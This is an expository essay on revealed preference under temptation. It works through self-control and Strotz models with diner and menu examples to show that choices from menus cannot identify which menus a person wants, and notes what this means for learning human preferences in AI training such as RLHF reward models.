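# Can preferences be learned from choices alone when temptation is hidden?

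## Choosing from a menu and choosing between menus

Some diners who order a burger from a menu of salad and burgers like burgers more than salad. Others had hoped to eat salad but gave in once the burger was available. If asked that morning, they would have picked a restaurant without burgers. Anyone who chooses restaurants for these diners needs to know which kind each one is, but can't tell from the burger order alone.

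Economists, and now the people who train AI systems, routinely infer what people want from what they choose. Economists call this method *revealed preference*. It relies on assumptions about how choices relate to wants, and temptation can make one of them false in a way that can't be detected from the choices.

### Revealed preference

In economics, a *menu* is any set of options from which a person will later choose one. A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for every possible menu, the option or options the person picks from it. If it gives several, any of them would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the person pick something and that whatever they pick be on the menu.

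This definition is loose enough to allow choices that follow no ranking. To derive a ranking from a choice function, economists need a consistency condition, usually the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. It requires that if a person picks x from a menu that also contains y, they never pick y and reject x from another menu containing both. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, restates the classic theorem behind the method. Choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when the person picks the top-ranked options from every menu according to some ranking that compares every pair of options and is transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z). An observer can infer this ranking from the person's choices on two-item menus.

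Schenone gives a small example of how this can fail. When offered two fruits at a time, a shopper picks apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, and picks bananas and kiwis over dates. These choices form a consistent ranking with dates at the bottom. Yet when all four fruits are on offer, the shopper is happy to take either apples or dates, so the ranking from pairs does not predict the choice from the larger set.

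People can also break the axiom for sensible reasons, such as learning something from the menu itself. In a story from Luce and Raiffa, which Schenone retells, a diner prefers chicken to steak tartare until frog legs appear on the menu, and then orders the tartare, because a kitchen that serves frog legs is probably a good one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a visitor would stay at a friend's house for tea but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

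The tempted diner is a harder case because a person who gives in to burgers can still choose consistently. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) describes someone who struggles to control calories but whose choices at the table look exactly like those of a person who simply prefers high-calorie food. If the choices satisfy the weak axiom, an observer can conclude that some ranking governs them, but can't tell from the axiom whether the person would endorse that ranking.

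Economists rely on choices partly for practical reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* notes that prices and the choices of large groups are often the only data available. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, the economist records the first as at least as good as the second, and builds a ranking from many such purchases.

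Developers of AI systems have another reason to learn from choices, because people are bad at writing down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with an extremely long layover. In the paper's experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. An agent given only the 13 choices predicted 74% of people's later choices on average, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did.

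The margin is small, and how the agents were scored matters more here. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against what the subjects later chose. That seems fair enough for lotteries, but it would give a perfect score to an agent that ordered the burger for the tempted diner every time.

Choice data also play a central part in the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from a language model and say which is better, and the developer fits a *reward model*, a function that scores answers, to those comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a noisy reading of a difference in underlying quality. With r(x) for the score of answer x, the probability that a person picks x over y is

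$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

so people pick x more often the further its score lies above that of y. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls the training of large models to predict human choices the predominant approach to aligning frontier AI systems, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that much of the AI safety literature treats preferences as a target to infer from behaviour or feedback and then optimise. The fitted r is whatever score best accounts for the choices. Nothing in the formula distinguishes an answer that people value from one that they find hard to resist.

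### Kreps's two stages

We can tell the two diners apart by looking at an earlier decision. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose a single option from it. A person's first-stage ranking of menus is the *menu preference*, and the option they then pick from the chosen menu is the *second-stage choice*. Choosing between restaurants is the literal case, but the setting covers any action that widens or narrows what one can do later. In Lipman and Pesendorfer's supermarket example, the shopper stocks a pantry in the first stage and eats from it in the second.

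For a person without temptation (a *standard agent*) this extra stage is redundant. Such a person values a menu by its best option. If u(x) is the utility of option x, then the value W of a menu A is

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A} u(x)$$

and in the second stage the person picks whatever attains that maximum. An observer who has seen the standard agent choose from every pair of dishes therefore knows the whole ranking of dishes, can find the best dish on each menu, and can rank the menus by comparing those best dishes. Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, has two restaurants, one with fish and burgers and the other with burgers and salad. A standard agent who likes fish best goes to the first, one who likes salad best goes to the second, and one who likes burgers best does not care. Nobody needs to ask.

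In *Rationalizability of menu preferences*, Tyson (2017) states the condition Kreps used for this case, which is that the better of any two menus is exactly as good as the two combined. Extra options never hurt a standard agent, and they help only if one of them is better than everything already on the menu.

However, inferring a person's preferences over menus from the dishes they choose assumes that they judge restaurants by the same ranking they use to order at the table. The second-stage data cannot justify that assumption.

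Kreps was interested in people who want more options than the standard case can explain. Dean illustrates this with a choice of drinks for a day some months off, when windy and sunny weather are equally likely. Cocoa is worth 3 if the day is windy and 1 if it is sunny, while lemonade is worth 1 if it is windy and 2 if it is sunny. Committing now gives an expected value of 2 for cocoa or 1.5 for lemonade, but keeping both on the menu and choosing once the weather is known gives 2.5. The combined menu is therefore better than either drink alone, which violates the standard condition in favor of flexibility. Temptation violates it in the opposite direction, because it can make a smaller menu better.

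### Temptation as a preference over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, took over Kreps's setting and used it to define temptation by behaviour, with no appeal to what the person feels. Write A ≻ B when the person strictly prefers menu A to menu B, and A ∼ B when the person is indifferent. Then the burger tempts the person away from the salad if

{salad} ≻ {salad, burger}.

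A standard agent never has this preference, because the longer menu still contains the salad. Someone with this preference would rather the burger were not on the menu.

Such people fall into two types, distinguished by how they rank the menu {burger}. Some expect to give in and order the burger if it is on the menu, so for them the long menu is no better than a menu with only burgers: {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ∼ {burger}. Others expect to order the salad but find it unpleasant to resist the burger, so they rank the long menu between the short ones: {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}. People who resist order a salad, just as someone who has never cared for burgers would, so you can't tell from a salad order, any more than from a burger order, whether the person was tempted.

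The word "temptation" suggests vice, but the formal definition applies whether the tempting option is good or bad. Lipman and Pesendorfer mention people who will give money to a beggar they meet face to face, but would rather cross the street to avoid the meeting. Generosity formally tempts these people, because they give when choosing from a menu that includes giving, but prefer a menu without that option when choosing between menus. It would be odd to conclude that crossing the street expresses their better self. This is a reason to treat "commitment" and "temptation" as names for positions in a model, and to leave open which one deserves respect.

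### The self-control model and the Strotz agent

Gul and Pesendorfer's *self-control model* describes such a person with two utility functions. *Commitment utility*, u, measures how the person ranks options when bound in advance to a single one, that is, how the person ranks menus with one item on them. *Temptation utility*, v, measures how strongly each option tempts the person at the moment of choice. The value of a menu is

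$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The first term also describes the choice at the table, where the person picks the option with the highest u + v. This sum is the *choice utility*, w, a compromise between the plan and the craving. If the person picks x, the formula equals u(x) minus the *self-control cost*, which is the temptation utility of the most tempting item on the menu minus that of x. This cost is zero when the person gives in completely, or when the menu holds nothing more tempting than the dish they picked.

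Dean works through an example with three dishes:

| Dish | u | v | w = u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Faced with salad and a burger, this person gives in and orders the burger, since 5 is more than 4. That menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger, while a menu with only salad is worth 4. Faced with salad and fish, the same person resists the fish and orders the salad, but the fish is a little tempting, so the menu is worth 4 − 1 = 3.

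The *Strotz agent*, after the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote about the problem in 1955, is someone who always gives in and sees it coming. At the table this person picks the most tempting option and uses u only to break ties. In the first stage the person judges each menu by the commitment utility of the dish that will result:

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A} u(x) \quad \text{subject to } v(x) \ge v(y) \text{ for all } y \in A$$

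With Dean's numbers, the two models agree about some menus and part over others:

| Menu | Self-control model: choice and value | Strotz agent: choice and value |
|---|---|---|
| {salad} | salad, 4 | salad, 4 |
| {salad, fish} | salad, 3 | fish, 2 |
| {salad, burger} | burger, 1 | burger, 1 |
| {fish} | fish, 2 | fish, 2 |

Lipman and Pesendorfer explain how the two are related. As v is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, resisting temptation becomes harder, until in the limit the person never resists. Strotz thought of this as a change of preferences, with an early self trying to constrain a later one. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the person has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime, and these include a dislike of having certain things on the menu. The difference matters for welfare because removing the burger helps one of Strotz's two selves and harms the other,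 but makes Gul and Pesendorfer's single person better off.

Both models assume that people are *sophisticated*, meaning that they correctly foresee their second-stage choices, as *naive* people do not. Dean gives the example of a naive diner who expects to order by u alone, sees no harm in a menu with burgers on it, and then orders one. The self-control model also restricts how temptations combine. Because the same w governs every choice, a person who can resist fish in favour of salad, and a burger in favour of fish, can also resist a burger in favour of salad. Dean raises this as a point for discussion, and someone could plausibly manage each small temptation but not the large one.

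### Why the options are lotteries

In most of this literature the options are *lotteries*, such as a one-third chance of salad and a two-thirds chance of a burger. The utilities are linear in probability, which means the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Lotteries are used because the self-control formula adds and subtracts utilities, so the sizes of the numbers have to mean something. A ranking of dishes gives only an order, and any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well.

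Choices involving lotteries show the relative sizes of the differences between utilities. In Dean's table, the commitment utilities are 1 for the burger, 2 for fish and 4 for salad, so fish lies one third of the way from the burger to the salad. This can be tested, because a person with these utilities who must commit to one option in advance should be indifferent between fish for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of salad and a two-thirds chance of a burger.

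Using lotteries has drawbacks. Tyson regards the device as purely technical when risk is not essential to the phenomenon, and temptation is his example. People also have to rank menus of lotteries, when even menus of dishes are hard to rank. Gul and Pesendorfer further need people to be indifferent to whether a lottery is settled before or after they choose from the menu. And people's choices sometimes violate linearity. In a classic pattern that Ellis and Huang built into their experiment, people prefer a sure prize to a larger risky one, then switch to the larger prize when the experimenter scales down both probabilities by the same factor. This switch is inconsistent with linear utility. Subjects who showed such patterns more often were harder to predict, whether the AI agent worked from their choices or from their instructions.

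### Identification

The remaining idea, identification, comes from econometrics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, surveys more than two dozen terms for it and reduces them to one definition. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data, given the model, would determine it uniquely. Utilities need only be unique up to changes of scale that do not matter. For instance, doubling both u and v in Dean's table leaves every choice and every ranking of menus unchanged. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, the quantity is not identified, and no statistical method will recover it.

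In Lewbel's historical example, Philip Wright recognised in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More years of the same kind of price and quantity data would have traced the supply curve more precisely without revealing the demand curve.

Having too little data is a different and more ordinary problem than the one with the burger. Thirteen choices between lotteries are not enough to determine a person's attitude to risk, but further choices would narrow the estimate. *From Weights to Words* describes a harder version in AI training, where two answers may differ along thousands of features at once, so a comparison between them doesn't show which feature decided the choice. More comparisons, better varied, should help here too. Unreliable data are also a different problem from the burger. *Aligning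 to Illusions* describes experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for the one they had rejected. Subjects detected only 13% of the swaps at the time, and went on to justify choices they had never made, which is a good reason to doubt a single comparison.

Suppose none of these problems arise, and a learning algorithm has observed a person choose from every possible menu, without error and as often as needed. It has the complete choice function, so it can infer w, the choice utility, as well as anyone could. For a standard agent, this would also reveal which menus the person wants, but when temptation is possible, the complete choice function does not identify the menu preference. What has the algorithm learned about the person, and what other evidence could show whether the diner wanted the burger on the menu?

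## Why choices from a menu do not reveal which menu a person wants

The algorithm has learned the choice utility w, which is all it can learn from choices of this kind. In the self-control model w = u + v, so u and v affect the order only through their sum. Many pairs of u and v have the same sum but can imply completely different preferences about which restaurant to be in.

### Splitting the choice utility

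Take a person with utilities u and v, and let h be any function that gives a number to each option. Now imagine a second person whose commitment utility is u + h and whose temptation utility is v − h. Their choice utility is

$$(u + h) + (v - h) = u + v = w$$

so the two people pick the same options from every menu, including menus that nobody has offered them yet. They do not value the menus alike, though. The second person's value for a menu A is

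$$W_h(A) = \max_{x \in A} w(x) \;-\; \max_{y \in A}\,[v(y) - h(y)]$$

The first term is the same for both people, while the second depends on h. (If the options are lotteries, h has to be linear in probability, as u and v are. It can still give any numbers at all to the prizes.)

Because h is arbitrary, some self-control preference fits the choices for any proposed commitment utility û, whether û gives burgers a very high value or a very low one. Setting h = û − u gives the pair (û, w − û), which fits the choices. Every pair that fits has this form, apart from a rescaling of w that leaves the choices unchanged.

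One might hope for more from a person who wavers, ordering salad on some days and a burger on others. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, closed off this hope in a footnote. They study a self-control model in which u stays fixed but the temptation utility varies at random among v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_J, each with its own probability. Pick any other commitment utility û, and replace each temptation utility by

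$$\hat{v}_j = u - \hat{u} + v_j$$

with the probabilities left as they were. Then û + v̂_j = u + v_j for every j, so the new person maximises the same functions equally often, and the choice frequencies from every menu stay the same.

For instance, suppose a person has utilities u = (3, 2) for salad and burger, in that order. On half of all days there is no temptation, and on the other half the temptation utility is v = (0, 2). The choice utility u + v is then (3, 2) on the days without temptation and (3, 4) on the others, so the person orders salad half the time. Now suppose a second person has û = (2, 3), with temptation utility (1, −1) on half of all days and (1, 1) on the other half. The sums are again (3, 2) and (3, 4), so both people make the same choices equally often, but the first would commit to salad and sometimes gives in to burgers, while the second would commit to a burger and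 sometimes gives in to salad.

### Four diners

Without randomness, four diners are enough to show how much menu preferences can differ. Utilities are again in the order (salad, burger), and the last three columns give the value of each menu.

| Diner | u | v | w | Orders | {salad} | {burger} | {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | burger | 2 | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
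| B | (4, 1) | (−2, 2) | (2, 3) | burger | 4 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| C | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | salad | 3 | 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| D | (4, 0) | (−1, 2) | (3, 2) | salad | 4 | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Adding h = (2, −2) to A's commitment utility and subtracting it from A's temptation utility gives B. Doing the same with h = (1, −2) turns C into D. (The numbers are only comparable within a row, since nothing in the model puts two people's utilities on a common scale.)

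A and B both order the burger from a menu of salad and burger. A's menu preference is {burger} ∼ {salad, burger} ≻ {salad}, and B's is {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ∼ {burger}. If the restaurant stops serving burgers, the menu's value falls from 3 to 2 for A and rises from 1 to 4 for B. Their past orders do not reveal which of them would be better off after the change.

C and D both order the salad. C does not care whether the burger is on the menu, but D would prefer a menu without it. Although D never eats the burger, resisting it lowers the menu's value to D by 2 − (−1) = 3. Without the burger, D would eat the same salad, and the menu would be worth 4 instead of 1.

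From a burger order, the observer can infer that adding salad to a burger-only menu would do the diner no good. Suppose a diner has w = (2, 3), as A and B do, and commitment utilities a for salad and b for the burger. The long menu is then worth 3 − max(2 − a, 3 − b), which is the smaller of a + 1 and b, so it is never worth more than b, the value of the burger alone. This is an instance of a general rule that Lipman and Pesendorfer call sophistication, under which adding an option to a menu can raise its value only if the person then picks that option. But the observer cannot infer from a burger order whether adding burgers to a salad-only menu does harm, which is the question that matters for B.

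Even the weaker inference depends on people foreseeing their own choices. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a model by Igor Kopylov that adds a term to the value of a menu, κ times the commitment utility of the best item on it. A positive κ represents self-deception, where the person values having the salad available because they half believe they will order it. If B has a κ of 1, the three menus in the table are worth 8, 2 and 5. B now prefers the long menu to the burger alone, but still orders the burger. Since κ does not affect what a person orders, choices from menus do not identify it either.

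The same construction can hide a split in beliefs. In a model by Larry Epstein that Lipman and Pesendorfer also survey, a homeowner decides how much flood insurance to buy after a flood in a neighbouring community. On calm reflection the homeowner regards the two flood risks as unrelated, but the news tempts them to think their own house is in more danger. If α is the calm probability of a flood, β the tempting one and b the strength of the temptation, the homeowner buys insurance as if the probability were

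$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha + b\beta}{1 + b}$$

With a calm estimate of 2%, a tempting estimate of 10% and b = 1, the homeowner buys insurance as if the estimate were 6%. An insurer who studies those purchases will infer 6%, and would infer the same from a neighbour who had always calmly believed 6%. But only the first homeowner would have wanted to commit to a policy before the news came.

### The Strotz agent

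A Strotz agent's choices from menus reveal which options are more tempting, and they reveal commitment utility only when options are equally tempting. For example, two Strotz agents with temptation utility v = (0, 1) will both order the burger, even if one has commitment utility u = (4, 1) and wishes the burger were not on the menu, while the other has u = (1, 4) and is happy to have it.

Ties reveal a little more than this, but not enough. Dean's dishes have commitment utilities of 4 for salad, 2 for fish and 1 for a burger, and temptation utilities of 0, 1 and 4. Fish for certain is exactly as tempting as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of salad and a one-quarter chance of a burger. The Strotz agent breaks the tie by commitment utility and takes the lottery, which is worth 3.25 against 2 for the fish. An observer who found this exact tie, and knew it was a tie, would learn something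 about the commitment utility u.

Adding v to u gives commitment utilities of 4, 3 and 5. Options that tie on v gain the same amount, so every tie breaks as before (here 4.25 against 3). The agent therefore makes the same choices from every menu, but would now commit to the burger. For any two options that differ in temptation, adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of v can give either one the higher commitment utility. So even a complete record of a Strotz agent's choices, including ties, does not show whether the agent wanted the option it gave in to.

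Dekel and Lipman note that when temptation is random, choices from menus cannot in general distinguish the self-control model from Strotz's. The way people break ties sometimes distinguishes the two.

### Why no anomaly gives the temptation away

Unlike Schenone's fruit shopper, the tempted diner makes no inconsistent choices that could alert an observer to the temptation. Noor and Takeoka (2010) point out in *Uphill self-control* that the choices of a person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model must satisfy the weak axiom, because the person maximises a single function, w. Because w is linear in probability, choices between lotteries will also be consistent.

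A is a standard agent with no temptation, and B makes exactly the same choices as A. So B passes any test that A passes, including tests nobody has invented yet, as long as the test uses only choices from menus.

The problem does not depend on the particular way Gul and Pesendorfer combine the two utilities. Noor and Takeoka discuss a later, more general model by Gul and Pesendorfer, in which the value of a menu can depend in other ways on the highest w and the highest v it offers. Choices from a menu still maximise w and satisfy the weak axiom.

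*On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) proves that, for the family of choice models it studies, an observer can infer that something ranks below an option x only if x is involved in a violation of the weak axiom. Economists usually infer preferences from choices that are consistent. But when people might not be choosing what they prefer, the inconsistencies are what is informative, and the tempted diner's orders contain none.

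### What the learner can and cannot do with w

The choice utility is still useful for predicting choices. Suppose a learner has found that someone's w is 4 for salad, 3 for fish and 5 for a burger. It can predict that the person will order the salad from a menu of salad and fish, and will be indifferent between the salad and a coin flip between fish and a burger. It can make such predictions for every menu of these dishes and of lotteries over them, so an engineer who tests it on new orders will find no errors.

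However, w does not determine u, the self-control cost of any order, or the value of taking an option away. These are the quantities a learner needs if it is going to do more than predict, for instance by choosing the restaurant or by ordering for the person in advance. Suppose it does the latter and imposes a single dish. For each dish it might impose, there is a commitment utility that fits all the data and ranks that dish last:

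| Dish imposed | u (salad, fish, burger) | v = w − u | Value of imposed dish | Best single dish | Value of the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 4) | 1 | salad, 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Salad | (1, 2, 4) | (3, 1, 1) | 1 | burger, 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Fish | (4, 1, 2) | (0, 2, 3) | 1 | salad, 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

In every row u and v add up to (4, 3, 5), so the person always orders the burger when all three dishes are on offer. The same construction works for any option x the learner picks. Let û rank x below everything else and set the temptation utility to w − û. Because û can put x arbitrarily far down, the possible loss has no limit. Leaving the full menu in place does not solve the problem, because in the first row it is as bad as the worst single dish.

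Since the self-control cost is never negative, a learner that imposes the dish a person would have picked anyway never leaves them worse off than letting them pick it. This assumes that tastes are settled, unlike in Dean's example of cocoa and lemonade, and that people don't value choosing for its own sake. The guarantee is modest, because a learner could meet it by ordering burgers for B for life.

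The learner could guess whether the person is more likely to be A or B, but only from its prior assumptions, because the orders do not change the odds. The probability of any series of orders depends on u and v only through their sum, which is the same for A and B. If the learner starts with odds of ten to one in favour of A, the odds will still be ten to one after a million orders. Algorithms that infer a reward function from behaviour over time face a similar gap. For menus, the obvious remedy is to ask about the menus themselves.

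### When self-control gets harder

The argument so far holds only if what a person orders at the table maximises one fixed function. In some models it does not, and in some of those the choices give some evidence of temptation.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model the cost of self-control rises in proportion to the temptation a person resists. Noor and Takeoka replace this with a *convex* cost, one that rises faster and faster, so that resisting a large temptation is more than twice as hard as resisting one half its size. The value of a menu becomes

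$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\left[u(x) - \varphi\!\left(\max_{y \in A} v(y) - v(x)\right)\right]$$

where φ is the cost function. The person at the table picks whatever maximises the expression in the large brackets, which depends on the most tempting thing on the menu.

Lipman and Pesendorfer give utilities for a healthy dish, a small dessert and a large dessert, which they use with a closely related model. They also work with a cost equal to the square of the temptation resisted:

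| Option | u | v | Net value when only the healthy dish and small dessert are on offer | Net value when all three are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish | 10 | 0 | 10 − 2² = 6 | 10 − 4² = −6 |
| Small dessert | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 − 2² = 1 |
| Large dessert | −4 | 4 | not offered | −4 |

The dieter picks the healthy dish from the short menu and the small dessert from the long one. These two choices break the weak axiom, and an observer who trusts the model can use them to rank all three options by commitment utility, u, without asking about menus. The large dessert changed the dieter's choice without being chosen, which in this model it can do only by raising the level of temptation. A higher level adds most to the self-control needed to pick the least tempting dish. Since the change hurt the healthy dish more than the small dessert, the healthy dish must be less tempting. The dieter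 still picked it from the short menu, where it was also the harder one to pick, so it must have higher commitment utility than the small dessert. Finally, the dieter used self-control to pick the small dessert over the large one, so the small dessert must have higher commitment utility than the large one.

The inference relies on the assumption that an unpicked option can affect a choice only by tempting the person. Luce and Raiffa's diner, who switched to steak tartare on seeing frog legs, also changed their order because of a dish they did not want, but for reasons unrelated to temptation. Lipman and Pesendorfer discuss a closer match, the *compromise effect*, which Itamar Simonson documented in 1989. When people choose between a flat close to work and one further away but in better condition, adding a third flat that is even further away and in even better condition tends to shift them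 towards the middle one. This is the same pattern as with the desserts, so an observer who applied the self-control model would conclude that the tenant wants to commit to the short commute and is tempted by flats in better condition.

This can at least be tested, because the ordinary compromise effect works in both directions and the temptation version works in only one. If temptation is the cause, adding an even healthier and less tasty dish should not push the dieter towards the healthy one. Lipman and Pesendorfer, writing in 2011, knew of no evidence either way.

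Choices between lotteries also reveal convex costs. If a person will get what they pick only with some probability, the commitment utilities and the temptation shrink in the same proportion, but the cost of resisting shrinks faster. Offered just the healthy dish and the large dessert, the dieter in the table takes the dessert, which is worth −4, over the healthy dish, which is worth 10 − 16 = −6. Suppose a coin flip will then decide whether they get what they picked or nothing, with nothing worth 0 on both scales. The healthy dish is now worth 5 − 2² = 1 and the dessert −2, so the dieter picks the healthy dish. With this squared cost, the smaller the probability, the closer the choices come to following u alone. In the original self-control model, the cost shrinks in the same proportion as the utilities and the temptation, so the choice would never change.

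Noor and Takeoka connect this to two experimental findings. The first is the pattern that Ellis and Huang built into their lottery experiment. People take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In the convex model, the certain money is a temptation that people can resist once it is no longer certain. For the second, Keren and Roelofsma (1995) found that people who take a smaller reward now over a larger one later tend to switch to the larger one when both become uncertain. Both findings fit the model, but economists have other explanations for them, and Noor and Takeoka say that further experiments are needed to show that convex costs are the cause. Their theorems on how precisely u, v and φ can be determined start from a person's ranking of menus.

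### When willpower runs out

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2020), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, treat self-control as a limited resource instead of a loss of utility. A person with a willpower stock of K can choose an option only if the most tempting option on the menu is more tempting by at most K. Among the options that meet this condition, the person chooses the one with the highest commitment utility.

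In their example, a customer who is going to collect a rental car prefers in advance an economy car to a mid-size one and a mid-size one to a luxury one, but the temptation utilities are 0, 2 and 4 respectively. With K = 5, the customer can resist any temptation and takes the economy car. With K = 1, they take the luxury car if it is there and the mid-size one if it isn't. With K = 3, they take the economy car when the only alternative is the mid-size one. When the luxury car is also on offer, they can't choose the economy car and take the mid-size one instead.

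Only the customer with K = 3 violates the weak axiom. The customer with K = 1 chooses exactly like someone who loves large cars and has no self-control problem. So even in a model where choices can reveal temptation, they reveal it only in people who sometimes resist, and not in those who resist least, whom a learner would presumably most want to find.

Masatlioglu and his co-authors take the customer's commitment ranking as given, rather than recovering it from choices, and combine it with the choices to work out what tempts the person. This identifies the temptation ranking only in part. In one of their examples with four options, the data narrow the 24 possible temptation rankings to two. The result is useful to someone who already knows what the customer wanted beforehand, but the observer of burger orders does not know this.

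The choices may not settle which model is right, either. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that a person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model with utilities u and v (and no ties in u or in u + v) chooses exactly like a person with no willpower whose temptation utility is u + v. So the same choices could come from a compromise between plan and craving or from craving alone. They also show that, for any fixed and finite set of options, a model with convex costs can reproduce all the choices of a person with a constant stock of willpower.

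### When deliberation is occasional

The boldest claim to recover a hidden ranking from choices alone comes from Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*. They assume that a person deliberates with probability α and then picks the best option on the menu. Otherwise an automatic system picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to a fixed weight, a(x), that reflects how readily it comes to mind or catches the eye. The probability of picking x from a menu S is

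$$P(x, S) = (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{a(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} a(y)} + \alpha \cdot [\,1 \text{ if } x \text{ is the best in } S,\ 0 \text{ otherwise}\,]$$

Choice frequencies from menus of two and three options are enough to recover α, the weights and the whole deliberate ranking. The method compares the odds between two options before and after a third is added. If the automatic system made every choice, these odds would never change. But the best option in a menu also gets a bonus of α, which stays the same size as the menu grows and the automatic shares shrink. So if the best option remains the best after a third is added, its odds against its rival always rise. Three options give three such comparisons, and each of the six possible rankings produces a different pattern of rises and falls.

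In an example from Masatlioglu and Vu, option x is the best of four options under the model, even though people choose it least often in every menu for which there are data. In each pair, they pick x 40% of the time and its rival 60%. In the observed menus of three, they pick x 11/35 of the time and each of the others 12/35. The evidence for x is that its odds against y rise from 2/3 in the pair to 11/12 in the larger menu. In the model, x has an automatic weight of 0.1 where the others have 0.3, and the rest of its share comes from deliberation, which happens one time in five. The model also predicts that x will be the most popular choice, at 28%, when all four options are offered together, which an observer could test.

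The recovery relies on the assumptions that the automatic system follows the proportional rule exactly and that α is the same for every menu. Without these assumptions, a change in the odds could come from either system. Observers can test them against choice frequencies, and Masatlioglu and Vu report that their model fits one set of data on choices over time better than several standard models do.

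Choice frequencies cannot test what each part of the formula represents. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the formula also describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise chooses for themselves. The frequencies, the recovered ranking and the prediction of 28% would all be the same, but x would be the recommender's favourite and, judging by the weights that govern the choices this person makes for themselves, the option they like least.

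## What choices between menus reveal, and what they leave open

Diners A and B place the same orders, but they would answer differently if asked whether they would rather go to a restaurant that serves only salad or to one that also serves burgers. C and D would also give different answers from each other.

Suppose an observer could ask a person which menu they prefer in every pair of menus, and so knew the person's whole menu preference. The observer would know much more than the person's orders could show, but might still not know what the person orders.

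### Four conditions on a ranking of menus

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a menu preference fits the self-control formula, for some u and v, exactly when it meets four conditions. Three of them are familiar from the theory of choice under risk. The first is that the person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive. The second is continuity, which means that tiny changes to a menu do not make its value jump. A Strotz agent fails this condition. Such an agent eats the salad if the burger is slightly less tempting, but eats the burger if it is slightly more tempting, so a tiny change in the burger can drop the menu's value from that of the salad to that of the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer also proved a version with weaker continuity, which admits only Strotz agents and people with self-control.

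The third condition is *independence*. If a person prefers menu A to menu B, they still prefer A after both have been mixed with the same third menu in the same proportion. Noor and Takeoka's model of convex self-control costs violates this condition but satisfies the fourth.

The fourth condition, *Set Betweenness*, is the one about temptation. Write A ≽ B when the person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines them. The condition is

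$$A \succeq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B$$

so the combined menu ranks somewhere between its two parts. A standard agent meets it trivially, because for them the combined menu is exactly as good as the better part.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the condition from three assumptions: an option the person doesn't pick can never make them better off, options can be ranked by how tempting they are, and only the most tempting option on a menu matters. Suppose the person would pick x from the combined menu, and y is the most tempting option on it. The combined menu can't be better than whichever part contains x, because the person could pick x there and face no more temptation. It also can't be worse than whichever part contains y, because anything they would have picked from that part is still available and the strongest temptation is the same. So the value of the combined menu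 lies between the values of the two parts.

People can violate this in either direction. Someone who wants flexibility may like the combined menu better than both parts, as in the earlier example of cocoa and lemonade. Temptation can push the combined menu below both parts. For example, a person may want to eat salad, which is worth 4 to them, but crave chocolate on half of all days and crisps on the other half. They always give in, and both snacks are worth 0. A menu of salad and chocolate is worth 2, because the person eats the salad on crisps days, and a menu of salad and crisps is worth 2 for the same reason. But a menu with all three is worth 0, because the person gives in every day.

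Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation would violate Set Betweenness if it were random or built up as options were added. They exclude these cases to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may matter in applications, and propose weaker axioms. The snack example supports their objection, since the person in it is not unusual. If someone violates Set Betweenness, an observer can reject the self-control model but can't conclude that the person isn't tempted.

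### Reading off u and v

If a person meets the four conditions, the observer can find u from their choices between one-item menus. Finding v is harder because a person with self-control never acts on v alone.

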